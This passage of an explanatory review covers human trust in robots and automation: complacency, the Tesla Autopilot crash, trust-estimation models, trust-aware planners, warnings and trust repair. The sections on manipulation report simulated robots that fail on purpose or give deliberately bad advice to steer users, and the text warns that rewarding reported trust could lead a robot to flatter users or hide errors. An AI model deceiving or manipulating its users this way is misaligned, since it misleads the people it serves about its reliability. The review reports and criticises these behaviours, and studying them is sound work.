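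Neville Moray, who ran the early pasteurization experiments, objected that missing a failure does not prove complacency. Someone watching several instruments should look least often at the one that rarely fails, and will sometimes miss a failure even with the best possible strategy. To show complacency, researchers have to compare how often people check a machine with how often they should. This is a fair criticism of studies that record only missed failures. But if looking away is reasonable most of the time, designers will not achieve much by telling people to pay attention.

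### Partly automated driving

The longer a partly automated car drives well, the less reason the driver has to watch, and the less prepared they are to take over within seconds when it fails.

Making automation more reliable can therefore improve safety less than expected. Suppose a car needs its driver to step in once every 1,000 miles, and the driver watches the road 90 percent of the time. Over 100,000 miles, the car will fail 100 times, and the driver will be unprepared for about 10 of those failures. If an improved system fails only once every 5,000 miles, it will fail 20 times over the same distance. But if the driver now watches the road only half the time, he or she will still be unprepared for about 10 failures.

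One example is a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, on March 23, 2018. A Tesla Model X with its Autopilot system on steered out of its lane into the area between a highway and an exit ramp, where it hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 miles per hour. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2020 report, Autopilot had been on for nearly 19 minutes. In the last six seconds, the car detected no hands on the wheel, and the driver neither braked nor steered away.

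The board found that Autopilot steered the car off course because of its limitations, and that the driver failed to respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on the system. His failure to respond was an error of omission. He had told his family that the car had steered toward the same barrier before. Like the people in the staged fire, he kept relying on a machine he had seen fail, but he had also seen it work on many other journeys.

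The board put some of the blame on the driver, but it also named Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers as a contributing factor. The car monitored attention by sensing whether the driver's hands were turning the wheel slightly, and a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone.

Drivers also adapt to such monitoring. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organization funded by insurers, reported a study of 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about a month. Together they triggered more than 3,800 attention warnings. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel, and over time they let fewer warnings escalate. The warnings may not have made them watch the road, since a driver can learn to nudge the wheel and go back to what they were doing. Eye-tracking cameras are harder to get around in this way, but a driver can still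 look at the road while thinking about something else.

### Using trust to exploit people

In all these cases the machine was faulty or limited, but someone can also use a machine to deliberately exploit people's trust. Security researchers call it *social engineering* when an attacker manipulates people into giving up information or access. Booth's robot is an example. It sent live video and sound to a hidden operator, so everyone who held the door open also let a stranger watch and listen inside the dormitory.

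Alexander Aroyo and colleagues tested social engineering more directly in 2018, using a treasure hunt in which a childlike humanoid robot helped people look for hidden objects. According to their later review, the robot obtained sensitive personal information from participants, got them to follow its suggestions, and persuaded them to gamble money. In another experiment, a highly human-like robot with apparent authority got people to obey morally questionable requests that broke rules set beforehand.

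The experiments show that a robot can do these things, but not that it does them better than a person. People also answer personal questions from friendly strangers, and a fair test would have a human helper make the same requests. Robots do have practical advantages for an attacker, however, because they can record everything and run the same script in thousands of homes.

Children and patients are especially vulnerable. A child may treat a robot as a friend who can keep a secret, and a patient may tell a care robot about drinking or missed medication without knowing who receives the recording. Aroyo and colleagues list children and older people among those more likely to form false beliefs about what a robot is. They also note that robots can give an impression of empathy to draw a particular response from the user. Parents of children with movement problems may be too emotionally invested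 to judge the risks of powered exoskeletons well.

Yet people's readiness to confide in a machine can help patients. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues had people answer health-screening questions from an animated on-screen interviewer. Some believed that a computer controlled it, and others that a person did. Those who believed it was a computer reported less fear of disclosing personal information and tried less hard to make a good impression, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. A doctor who learns about a patient's depression or drug use this way can offer treatment that the patient might never have asked for.

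This benefit depends on patients believing that nobody will judge them for what they say. If a company stores the conversation and passes it to an insurer or employer, that belief is wrong, and the patient has revealed more than they would have told a doctor, who must keep it confidential.

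## Mathematical models that estimate trust and plan around it

If a robot could estimate its user's trust, it could warn a user who trusts it too much, ask for help from one who trusts it too little, put off a risky job until the user is likely to allow it, or hand over control. Measuring trust with questionnaires interrupts the task, so researchers build mathematical models that estimate it from what a robot can record, such as its own failures and the moments when the user takes over.

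### Inferring trust from what people do

In 2015, Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek introduced the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo), which later researchers have extended or used as a comparison. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes the model in full. OPTIMo suits teams in which a person supervises a robot and sometimes takes over. In Xu's tests, a simulated drone used a camera to follow highways, forest paths and coastlines, and the supervisor could steer it with a gamepad whenever it strayed.

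OPTIMo is a *dynamic Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables, repeated for each moment in time, with arrows showing which variables affect which. Trust is the hidden variable and runs from 0 to 1. The robot can observe its own performance, whether the supervisor is intervening, and whether there is an outside reason to intervene, such as a new target. The supervisor also occasionally presses a button to report that their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same, or gives a full rating of it.

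The model updates its estimate every few seconds. It starts by predicting how the robot's performance has changed the supervisor's trust:

*t*ₙ = *t*ₙ₋₁ + *w*₀ + *w*₁*p*ₙ + *w*₂(*p*ₙ − *p*ₙ₋₁)

Here *t*ₙ is trust in the current time window, *p*ₙ is the robot's performance, and the weights *w* differ from person to person. Because the prediction may be wrong, the model spreads it out into a bell curve of possible values. It then gives more weight to the values that fit what the supervisor did:

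new belief in *t*ₙ ∝ Σ P(supervisor's actions | *t*ₙ, *t*ₙ₋₁) × P(*t*ₙ | *t*ₙ₋₁, performance) × old belief in *t*ₙ₋₁

The sum runs over every possible earlier level of trust, and ∝ means that the model rescales the results to add up to 1.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the model estimates a 70 percent chance that a supervisor's trust is high and a 30 percent chance that it is low. A supervisor with high trust would take over 10 percent of the time, and one with low trust 60 percent. If the supervisor takes over, the estimated chance that trust is low rises to 0.3 × 0.6 ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 72 percent.

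In Xu's model, as fitted to one participant, trust rises by 0.0064 for every three seconds of good performance. It falls by 0.0118 in the first three seconds of a failure and by 0.0089 in every three seconds of failure after that. Nine seconds of failure therefore lower trust by about 0.03, and recovering that takes about 15 seconds of good performance. When this person's trust is steady, the model predicts that they will almost certainly take over at a trust of 0.8 and almost never at 0.9. People are probably not that consistent, and a threshold this sharp may come from fitting the model to only five short sessions.

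Xu tested OPTIMo on 21 people, using five sessions to fit each person's weights and five more to check the predictions. The typical error in predicting a trust rating was 0.16 when the model updated every three seconds and 0.12 when it updated once per session. A regression model that Lee and Moray proposed in 1992 had an error of 0.32 when Xu fitted it to each person using similar information. Its error fell to 0.14 when Xu fitted it to everyone together and added an outside measure of performance that a working robot would not normally have.

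These are useful results, but each person gave only five ratings in the test sessions. OPTIMo's predictions correlated significantly with the ratings for only a third of participants, even by a lenient standard (p < 0.10). The model may estimate a person's general level of trust well without following its rises and falls.

The causal arrows in the diagram are also assumptions. In OPTIMo, an intervention results from low trust or an outside cause, but taking over might itself lower trust, or a supervisor might take over because they are bored and want to steer. Kok and Soh warned that such a diagram is not guaranteed to match the real causes.

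Xu then built robots that respond to these estimates. When the supervisor's trust falls sharply, the robot slows to 60 or 80 percent of its speed and steers more smoothly, which limits the damage and hints that it needs help. Xu reports that this made teams more efficient in simulations and field trials. But the robot responds only to lost trust, so a supervisor who keeps trusting it while it fails would get no hint.

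### Counting successes and failures

A simpler model keeps two running totals, *a* for good experiences and *b* for bad ones. Expected trust is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The totals define a *beta distribution*, a curve over values from 0 to 1 that narrows as experience builds up, so the model also shows how uncertain its estimate is.

In the example below, *a* and *b* both start at 2. Each success adds 1 to *a*, and each failure adds 3 to *b*. These weights are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

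| Events so far | *a* | *b* | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Five successes | 7 | 2 | 0.78 |
| Then one failure | 7 | 5 | 0.58 |
| Then 10 successes | 17 | 5 | 0.77 |
| Then an 11th success | 18 | 5 | 0.78 |

One failure undoes about 70 percent of the trust that five successes built, and it takes 11 more successes for trust to pass its earlier level. These weights probably make failures count too much. The failure lowers trust by 19 points, while a sixth success would have raised it by only 2. In Yang and colleagues' picture-recognition experiment, wrong advice lowered trust about three times as much as correct advice raised it. The model can produce a gap of about that size even with equal weights, because a failure that added only 1 to *b* would still lower trust by 8 points, compared with the 2-point gain from a success.

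In this model, a failure also lowers trust less when the user has more experience with the robot. After 50 successes, the same failure would lower trust from 0.96 to 0.91. This is sensible if the robot's ability stays the same, but if a software update makes the robot worse, a user who behaves as the model describes would be slow to notice.

Over many tasks, expected trust settles at *rs*/(*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*), where *r* is the robot's success rate and *s* and *f* are the weights of a success and a failure. With equal weights, it settles at the success rate. With the weights in the table, expected trust in a robot that succeeds 90 percent of the time settles at only 0.75. If people's trust works like this, and a trust of 0.75 means expecting the robot to succeed three times in four, people will trust a good robot too little even after long experience with it.

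Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming*, fitted the starting totals and the two weights to data from 39 participants. The participants steered four simulated drones searching for threats and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most people, a failure had a larger weight than a success. For each participant, the model started with typical values from the other 38 and adjusted them to that person's ratings. After ten training trials, it received only one new rating every ten trials, and its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1.

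On the same data, Lee and Moray's regression model had an error of 0.101 and OPTIMo had an error of 0.139, the reverse of their ranking in Xu's main comparison. This is probably because Guo and Yang gave all three models only the robot's performance history. The models therefore had the same inputs, but OPTIMo lacked the data on user interventions that it relies on. Interventions are worth using to estimate trust when users often take over from the robot, but they may not be available when the robot only gives advice.

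Guo and Yang did not test the simplest alternative, which is to assume that trust has stayed the same since the last rating. Most participants' trust became stable after the first trials, so this rule might have done well. The model was also less accurate when people gave ratings less often. Its error was 0.059 with a rating every two trials and 0.085 with one every 25.

### People who do not fit the model

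Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types. *Bayesian decision makers* changed their trust roughly as the model predicted. The trust of *oscillators* swung widely, and *disbelievers* almost always reported very low trust.

*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) found the same types when a robot gave people recommendations in a series of linked decisions. Disbelievers were less extroverted and less agreeable than the others and expected less of the robot. Oscillators were more frustrated than the Bayesian decision makers.

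If a short survey could identify a new user's type, a robot could adapt to it from the start. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) studied 130 people using a threat detector that was right only 62 to 70 percent of the time. They again found the three types, and predicted each person's type from seven traits, including neuroticism and extraversion, with 70 percent accuracy. That is no better than guessing that everyone belonged to the largest group, which contained 91 of the 130 people.

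Some disbelievers may also have judged the detector correctly. In the 62 percent condition, it raised 44 alarms in 100 trials, and only 8 were true. Of its 56 all-clear reports, 54 were correct. A sensible user would have doubted the alarms and trusted the all-clears, but a single trust score cannot show that difference. Chung and Yang found that disbelievers were the least likely to follow the detector without checking, which was often wise given how many alarms were false.

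Another approach groups people by how their trust responds to the robot. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) had 51 people supervise a group of simulated robots that searched for survivors. Their model is linear, like OPTIMo's prediction step, but it uses one set of weights when the robots perform well and another when they perform badly, so it can describe people who lose trust quickly and regain it slowly. Williams and colleagues fitted it to individuals, to clusters of similar people and to everyone together. They suggest that the cluster version could monitor trust with few ratings, because a robot would only need to identify a new user's cluster.

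Researchers also use such estimates to study what a robot should do after it fails. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimates trust, which can't be observed directly, in real time to compare apologies, explanations and denials.

### Planning with hidden trust

An estimate of trust is useful only if it changes what the robot does. A *Markov decision process* is a standard way to plan a series of actions. It lists the possible states of the world, the available actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), the robot cannot see part of the state, such as a person's trust, so it assigns probabilities to what that part might be and updates them as it acts.

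Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built such a planner for a robot arm that clears a table with a person. The table holds three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The state consists of which objects are left and the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot's action is to reach for an object, and the person can let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. Both share these rewards:

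| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in | Success rate above which letting the robot try pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 | 67% |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 75% |

The last column follows from the rewards. Someone who thinks the robot succeeds 70 percent of the time should let it take the can but not the glass.

In the planner's model, people are more likely to make the better choice but don't always make it. If the expected reward of letting the robot try is *v*, a person lets it try with probability 1/(1 + e^−*v*). When a person's estimate of the robot's success rate rises from 70 to 90 percent, this probability rises from 35 to 86 percent for the glass, but only from 67 to 71 percent for a bottle. Trust therefore affects the decision most for the glass, which is the riskiest object.

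To learn how trust changes, Chen and colleagues had 222 people do the task online with videos of the robot and rate their trust after each object. Trust rose when people let the robot try and it succeeded, and fell when it failed. When people stepped in, trust stayed the same or fell slightly, because they learned nothing about what the robot could do.

This explains why the planner begins with the bottles. People are likely to let the robot try them even if they trust it little, and each success makes them more willing to let it try the glass later. If the robot reached for the glass first, many people would stop it, and it would lose the chance to earn trust or the largest reward.

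Chen and colleagues compared this planner with one that ignored trust and took the most valuable object first. In an online experiment with 201 people, participants stepped in 31 percent less often for the glass and 54 percent less often for the can when the robot planned around trust. In a laboratory experiment with a real robot arm and 20 people, participants stepped in 71 percent less often for the glass and never for the can. Planning around trust also led to higher team rewards in both experiments.

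The result supports doing easy tasks first but is weaker evidence for the planner itself. Starting with the glass is about the worst order for a robot that people do not yet trust, and a fixed rule of taking the bottles first might have done just as well. The robot also never failed in either experiment, so every intervention was a mistake. Chen and colleagues' model of people's choices fitted the data only slightly better with trust than without it (log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40), and the version with trust had more adjustable parameters.

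### When managing trust becomes manipulation

Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that would drop the glass nine times in ten. Too much trust is harmful in this case, because the best outcome is for the person to step in. They gave the robot the option of failing on purpose. It reached for the can first to see whether the person would intervene. If the person did not, the robot inferred that trust was high and deliberately failed with the bottles, so that the person would stop it when it reached for the glass. Its average reward was −1.33, slightly better than the −1.67 earned by a robot that tried to maximize trust.

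The person makes the right decision about the glass, but for a false reason. They now think the robot is bad with bottles, which it handles well, and they do not know that it failed on purpose. A warning that the robot often drops glasses would correct their belief about glasses without giving them a false one about bottles. Chen and colleagues used a robot arm that could not speak, and they doubt that warnings are enough once a machine has worked well for a long time, citing Tesla drivers who ignore instructions to keep their hands on the wheel. This is a fair point about warnings, but people who discovered that a robot had been failing on purpose might reasonably stop trusting anything it did.

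Even the honest strategy of starting with easy tasks could mislead people. It worked well in the experiments because the robot could lift the glass. A robot that was good only with bottles could use the same order to gain trust it did not deserve. Chen and colleagues' planner would avoid this because it loses 9 points for a broken glass, but it can avoid only the harms its designers included in the rewards.

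*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) reports a more disturbing strategy from a simulation in which a robot scouts 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear before entering each one. The robot's reward depends only on the person's health and the time taken. If the robot is programmed to assume that people who distrust it will ignore its advice, it advises honestly. But if it assumes that they will do the opposite of what it says, low trust becomes as useful as high trust for steering them. The robot then deliberately gives a distrustful person bad advice, expecting them to reject it, and drives their trust down further.

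Guo and colleagues mostly corrected this by giving the robot a bonus for gaining trust, with the largest bonus at the first sites. When trust started low and the robot's sensors were accurate, the bonus raised average final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 but lowered the mission score from −768 to −833. When trust started high, the bonus barely lowered the score. Even with the bonus, the robot still manipulated people at the last site, because there were no later sites where it would need their trust.

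The simulation involved no real people, and few users may do the exact opposite of what they are told. A wrong assumption about how people respond also lowered the simulated mission score. When the robot expected people to do the opposite but they ignored it, the score at low trust was −809, compared with −711 when the robot's assumption was correct.

In this simulation, the robot earned the trust bonus when its advice turned out to match the threat, so the bonus rewarded correct advice. If a company instead rewarded a robot whenever users said they trusted it more, the robot might flatter them or hide its errors. A trust bonus is therefore not a general solution, and forbidding deliberate bad advice and staged failures outright seems safer than relying on a bonus to discourage them.

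High trust is also a poor sign of a successful team, so a robot that aimed only for high trust could mistake a failing team for a good one. In the simulations in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (March 2026), the scenario with an unreliable robot had the highest trust, 73.2 out of 100, and the lowest task success, 33.4 percent. This is odd because reliability had the strongest effect on trust elsewhere in the study, so other settings in that scenario probably outweighed it.

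*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes a more modest aim, called *trust satisficing*, which allows for changes in trust, and in how much trust a team needs, even when nothing has gone wrong. The robot would estimate trust from indirect measures during a mission and adapt its behavior, and people would take more control when a decision involved a value judgment. Giving people this control addresses some of the worry about manipulation, because they can still decide what the team should try to achieve.

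### How trust carries over between tasks

Most of these models represent each person's trust as a single level, although trust can depend on the task. Letting trust differ between tasks is one way to meet Kok and Soh's third challenge, which was to build models rich enough for real settings.

In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) studied how people's experience with a machine on one task affects their trust in it on other tasks. They showed 32 people a household robot that moved objects and drove around a room, and a simulated self-driving car that parked and handled junctions. Participants rated their trust in the machine for three tasks, watched it succeed or fail at two others, and then rated their trust for the first three again.

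Trust carried over mainly to similar tasks. After the household demonstrations, people's trust in the robot to do a task of the same kind differed by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale from their trust in it to do the task they had seen. For a different kind of task, the gap was 1.78 points. Trust still changed a little for different kinds of task, so someone who sees a robot drop a cup may also become less confident that it can find the door. After successes with household tasks, trust carried over more readily to tasks that people thought were easier.

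Soh and colleagues then modeled trust as a function that gives a trust level for each task. They used word descriptions, such as "pick and place a glass cup", to place tasks on a map where similar tasks lie close together. Success or failure at one task changes trust more for nearby tasks than for distant ones. They built one version on Bayes' rule, one on a neural network and one on both. All three predicted trust for new tasks and new users better than earlier models that used a single trust level.

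A home robot with such a model could recognize that a user who lets it carry laundry may not want it to carry a baby. It could also detect possible overtrust, such as when a user who has seen it carry a hundred plates assumes that it can lift a person. The evidence is limited to young adults recruited on a university campus. Soh and colleagues also avoided catastrophic failures, and a robot that injured someone might lose trust for every task at once.

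### Capability, intention and what the user believes

Yaqi Xie and colleagues found, in the experiment that Kok and Soh cite, that reliance also depends on how trust in a robot's capability combines with trust in its intention. A model that represents trust as a single number cannot distinguish a user who thinks a delivery robot is clumsy from one who thinks it is spying. Careful driving might reassure the first user but would not reassure the second.

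Most of the planners described here do not model intention. Chen and colleagues assume that people will not expect the robot to deceive them, because they and the robot share a goal. This assumption is reasonable for clearing a table, but it would be hard to keep if the robot started dropping bottles on purpose.

Other researchers also model the user's wider beliefs and goals. They call this approach *theory of mind*, after the human ability to work out what other people think and want. For example, a robot might estimate how willing a person is to change plans. It can then steer a flexible person toward a better plan, or adapt to someone who insists on their own plan to avoid losing their trust. Kok and Soh note that this approach accounts for more of what people do than a model of trust alone, but is harder to build and needs more computing.

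The approaches can also work together. *ToP-ToM* (2023) describes a card-playing robot whose policy combines theory of mind with a beta model of a player's trust. The researchers trained the policy with simulated people, so it learned to respond to people who behave as the researchers assumed. A robot that models its user's beliefs in more detail would be better able to manipulate that user if its rewards favored manipulation.

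Kok and Soh also proposed using neural networks to turn video, sound and bodily signals into a few hidden variables that a trust model could use. A robot could then estimate trust from more than its own failures and the user's interventions. But researchers would still need people's ratings or choices to train and check such a model, and any faults in those measures would carry over into it.

### What a mathematical proof can guarantee

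A trust model estimates how much the user trusts the robot, but not whether the robot deserves that trust. *Formal verification* addresses the second question. Engineers describe a system mathematically and prove that the description meets a stated property. In *model checking*, a program examines every state the description allows, including rare ones that a test might never produce. Kok and Soh's second challenge was to connect such guarantees with human trust, and in 2020 they found very little work that did so.

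One study they describe applied verification and validation to a robot that hands objects to people. Handovers suit this approach because it is easy to state the main risk, which is that the robot lets go before the person has a firm grip. A model might include the position of the person's hand, the reading from a grip sensor and the robot's decision to open its fingers. The program can then check whether any sequence of events leads the robot to let go too soon, or calculate how likely this is.

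Suppose the sensor wrongly reports a firm grip once in 10,000 handovers. Over 50 handovers, the chance of at least one error is about 0.5 percent, so engineers could prove that it is below 1 percent. If the workers put on thick gloves and the sensor then makes the error once in 500 handovers, the chance rises to about 9.5 percent, and the proof is still correct only for workers without gloves.

Kok and Soh describe a study that adds trust to the logic as an operator, a symbol that turns a statement such as "the car will brake" into "the passenger trusts that the car will brake". Engineers can combine this logic with a model that gives the probability of each event, then check whether the whole system has the properties they want. One useful property, which would rule out one form of overtrust, is that whenever the passenger's trust in the brakes is above 90 percent, the brakes work more than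 90 percent of the time.

To prove such a statement, engineers need a model of the passenger as well as the car. They can measure how often brakes fail, but they have to use ratings and behavior to infer how trust changes, and some people's trust fluctuates in ways the models do not predict. Kok and Soh said that verification tools would have to scale up to handle the complexity of people and robots working together. Faster tools could check a larger model, but they could not show that it describes real passengers accurately.

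## What a robot can show or say to correct trust

A planner can change a user's trust indirectly by choosing which task a robot does first. The robot can also change trust directly by demonstrating its abilities, warning its user or apologizing after an error. Researchers often judge these methods by whether they raise trust, but a method that raises trust in every robot misleads people whose robots perform poorly.

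Suppose one robot succeeds at 90 percent of its tasks and another at 50 percent, and users estimate how often each will succeed.

| | Estimate for the 90 percent robot | Estimate for the 50 percent robot |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 75% | 65% |
| Apology | 85% | 75% |
| Honest account of the robot's limits | 85% | 50% |

The apology makes users' estimates of the good robot more accurate, but it also makes them overestimate the bad one by 25 points instead of 15. The honest account improves both estimates. A researcher who tested only the good robot would find the two messages equally effective, so an experiment can show that a message calibrates trust only if it varies how good the machine is.

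### Demonstrating critical states before use

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) proposed showing people what a self-driving car does in *critical states*, the moments when its choice matters most. A buyer who hears that the car has driven a million miles without an accident does not learn which situations it still cannot handle. A test ride may not help much either, because on most stretches of road almost any reasonable action turns out fine.

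Their method suits software that has learned by trial and error and that estimates the long-run value *Q*(*s*, *a*) of taking action *a* in situation *s*. A situation is critical if the best action is worth much more than the average one:

max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − average *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *t*

The designer chooses the threshold *t*. On an empty road, braking, changing lanes and keeping speed might be worth 9, 10 and 10, so the best action beats the average by only 0.3. If the car in front brakes hard, the same actions might be worth 10, −50 and −80, so the best action beats the average by 50.

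Users who see the car do the wrong thing in a critical state can refuse to ride in it. They can also notice which situations are missing from the examples. If the examples show pedestrians crossing only at crosswalks, users know to be ready to take over when someone crosses elsewhere.

In the main experiment, 60 people judged two programs that steered a simulated car along a highway. The programs crashed about equally often, but the one with less training failed in a few simple situations. One group saw ten critical states for each program, another watched a minute of driving, and a third saw randomly chosen moments. Everyone then said how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Only the group that saw critical states was significantly more likely to take control from the less-trained program.

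This is evidence of calibration because the programs differed in quality. Seeing critical states made people less likely to take over from either program, so the method also raised trust. Direct ratings of trust are weaker evidence, because they were higher for the better program but not significantly so.

In an earlier test with 72 people and the video game Pong, trust fell sharply when the examples showed a wrong move, but not when they left out an important situation. People seem to notice errors more easily than gaps, even though they need to notice gaps to know when to take over. The structured first sessions that Pagliarani and colleagues proposed for home robots could therefore include hard cases and make clear which ones the robot cannot handle.

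### Movements and explanations during use

When a robot arm cannot lift a heavy cup, a bystander may not know whether it is too weak, broken or waiting for permission. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) programmed an arm to act out the attempt. The gripper stays on the cup while the elbow rises as the gripper would have. The arm does this three times, moving quickly on the attempt and more slowly on the way back.

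In one study, 120 people watched videos of a robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a cup or opening a locked cabinet. Of those who saw the robot make expressive movements, 95 percent correctly identified what it was trying to do, compared with 60 percent of those who saw it simply repeat its failed action. The movements also helped people work out why it had failed.

People also rated the expressive robot as more trustworthy, although both versions failed every task. Their higher trust could be reasonable, since a robot that makes its limits obvious is easier to work with safely. But the experiment had no capable robot for comparison, so although it shows better understanding and higher trust, it can't show whether that trust was better calibrated.

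Explanations can also stop trust from falling when a robot does something unexpected for a good reason. *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025) describes a simulated military mission in which a robot departed from its plan. When the robot explained why, people did not come to see it as less trustworthy, and their workload did not increase. The robot spoke only in the version with explanations, so its voice may have helped. But speech made no difference during routine updates, which suggests that the content mattered. The experiment does not show whether a poor reason would have reassured people just as well.

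The timing of an explanation may also matter. *When Robots Say No* (2025) tests explanations that a robot gives while it is violating the user's trust rather than afterwards. It cites work by Nayyar and Wagner in which well-timed explanations raised trust.

### Warning people when they rely too much

A robot can also display how reliable it is at each moment, but people may see the display without changing what they do. In *run-time calibration*, software checks during use whether the user's trust matches the machine's trustworthiness, and intervenes if it does not.

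In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada had people look for potholes with a simulated drone. At each point on the route, participants could let the drone inspect the road or examine a picture themselves. The drone was right 90 percent of the time in good weather but only 50 percent once a thunderstorm began. Participants who inspected the pictures themselves were right at least 80 percent of the time in both kinds of weather. An indicator on the screen always showed the drone's current reliability.

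The software inferred trust from people's choices instead of measuring it directly. Like Lee and Moray's rule, it treated choosing the drone as a sign that people trusted it more than themselves. If the drone was less accurate than the person, the software counted that choice as overtrust. It gave a warning when overtrust occurred at the current point and at least one of the previous two. The table shows how often people inspected the road themselves.

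| Type of warning | Good weather | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% |
| Picture of the drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% |

The reliability display alone barely changed what people did. During the storm, only the group with the written warning inspected significantly more pictures themselves than the group with no warning. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the wording helped because it referred to the user's choice, whereas the other warnings only signaled danger. They also cite earlier studies in which continuous displays did improve calibration. Inspecting a picture took longer than using the drone, so the time limit gave participants another reason to keep using the drone.

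The written warning also significantly improved people's ability to tell potholes from undamaged road. People who received it got 72 percent of inspections right during the storm, compared with 60 percent for those without warnings, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups.

Because the drone's reliability changed, the experiment can show whether people corrected their overtrust. But the software warned participants only when relying on the drone was a bad idea, so they may have obeyed the warnings without reconsidering how far to trust the drone.

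### Estimating the gap between trust and trustworthiness

A more ambitious system estimates both trust and trustworthiness and subtracts one from the other. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built one around a chatbot. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, and the system recorded 144 steps. At each step it calculated

Δ = *H* − *M*

where *H* is the estimate of the user's trust and *M* the estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness, both from 0 to 1. *H* depends mostly on whether the user accepts the chatbot's answers, and partly on ratings. A hidden researcher updated *M* by recording faults and improvements. If Δ rose above a threshold, set at 0.06 to 0.08 depending on the task, the system told the user to check the output carefully. If Δ fell below minus the threshold, it told the user that the chatbot generally performed well.

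In one legal session, the user's estimated trust was 0.876 when the researcher planted a fault that lowered *M* to 0.492. The gap of 0.384 counted as overtrust. At the next step the estimate fell to 0.650, which reduced the gap to 0.158. But the researcher lowered *M* before the user had seen the faulty answer, so part of the apparent overtrust came from the timing of the measurements.

On their own, the general warnings had little effect, leaving users' estimated trust unchanged on 21 of 26 overtrust steps. Explanations that added information without correcting the answer raised users' trust in 7 of 10 cases but never raised *M*. When users already trusted the chatbot too much, these explanations narrowed the gap in only one of four cases.

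Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap in all six overtrust cases, but the researchers counted each correction as evidence of trustworthiness, which automatically raised *M*. A correction improves the answer but does not teach the user to trust the chatbot less. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their system has no dependable way to lower trust. They attribute this to designers borrowing explanations and corrections from research on trust repair.

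The drone warning may have worked better because it followed a specific choice and the user had an obvious alternative in looking at the picture. The chatbot's warning gave the same general advice each time, and users who doubted an answer still had to find out what was wrong with it. The comparison is only suggestive, since the chatbot study was small and the researchers chose when to intervene.

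### When the estimate of trustworthiness is wrong

The chatbot's starting score was 0.925, which was its underlying model's result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Users' estimated trust started at an average of 0.658. The system therefore classified all 15 people as undertrusting before they asked any questions.

Suppose the chatbot's true trustworthiness on a legal task were only 0.55. A user with a trust of 0.658 would overtrust it by about 0.11. But the system would calculate a gap of −0.27 and prompt this user to rely on the chatbot more, making the overtrust worse.

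The calculated gap equals the true gap plus any error in *H*, minus any error in *M*. With a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, a fairly small error in either estimate can cause a false warning or prevent a necessary one. The trust models that Xu and Guo and Yang tested had typical errors of about 0.07 to 0.16, so the error in estimating trust could often exceed the threshold by itself.

The chatbot system found a mismatch on 103 of its 144 steps. People may start to ignore warnings this frequent, as they do frequent false alarms. A threshold of 0.15 would have flagged only about half the steps, but it would also have missed smaller mismatches. The researchers set the lowest threshold for legal tasks, to make the system most sensitive where they judged the risk highest. But legal tasks triggered warnings least often, because the mismatches there were smaller.

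Okamura and Yamada avoided this problem by setting the drone's reliability themselves. A real drone would have to estimate its own accuracy, and fog could impair both its pothole detection and that estimate, so the warning could fail when users needed it most. Ding and colleagues recommend starting from the machine's performance on the same kind of task, or making no judgment about the user's trust until there is enough evidence. Withholding judgment seems safer than reassuring people based on a general test score.

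### Apologies and other repairs after an error

Esterwood and Robert (2022) describe four common forms of trust repair. An *apology* expresses regret, a *denial* rejects responsibility or blames someone else, an *explanation* gives a reason for the error, and a *promise* commits the robot to doing better. Some researchers also study *compensation*, or making up for the loss. According to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), researchers think apologies work by encouraging forgiveness, explanations by informing people, and denials largely by misinforming them. Even a denial that restores trust would therefore be a poor way to calibrate it.

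Experiments have had mixed results on which ways to repair trust work. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) cites a review that found no consistent pattern and little theory to explain the results. In 2025, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared attempts to repair trust with no attempt. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that apologies and explanations did best. The overall effect was statistically significant but small, and Esterwood called it "not practically meaningful".

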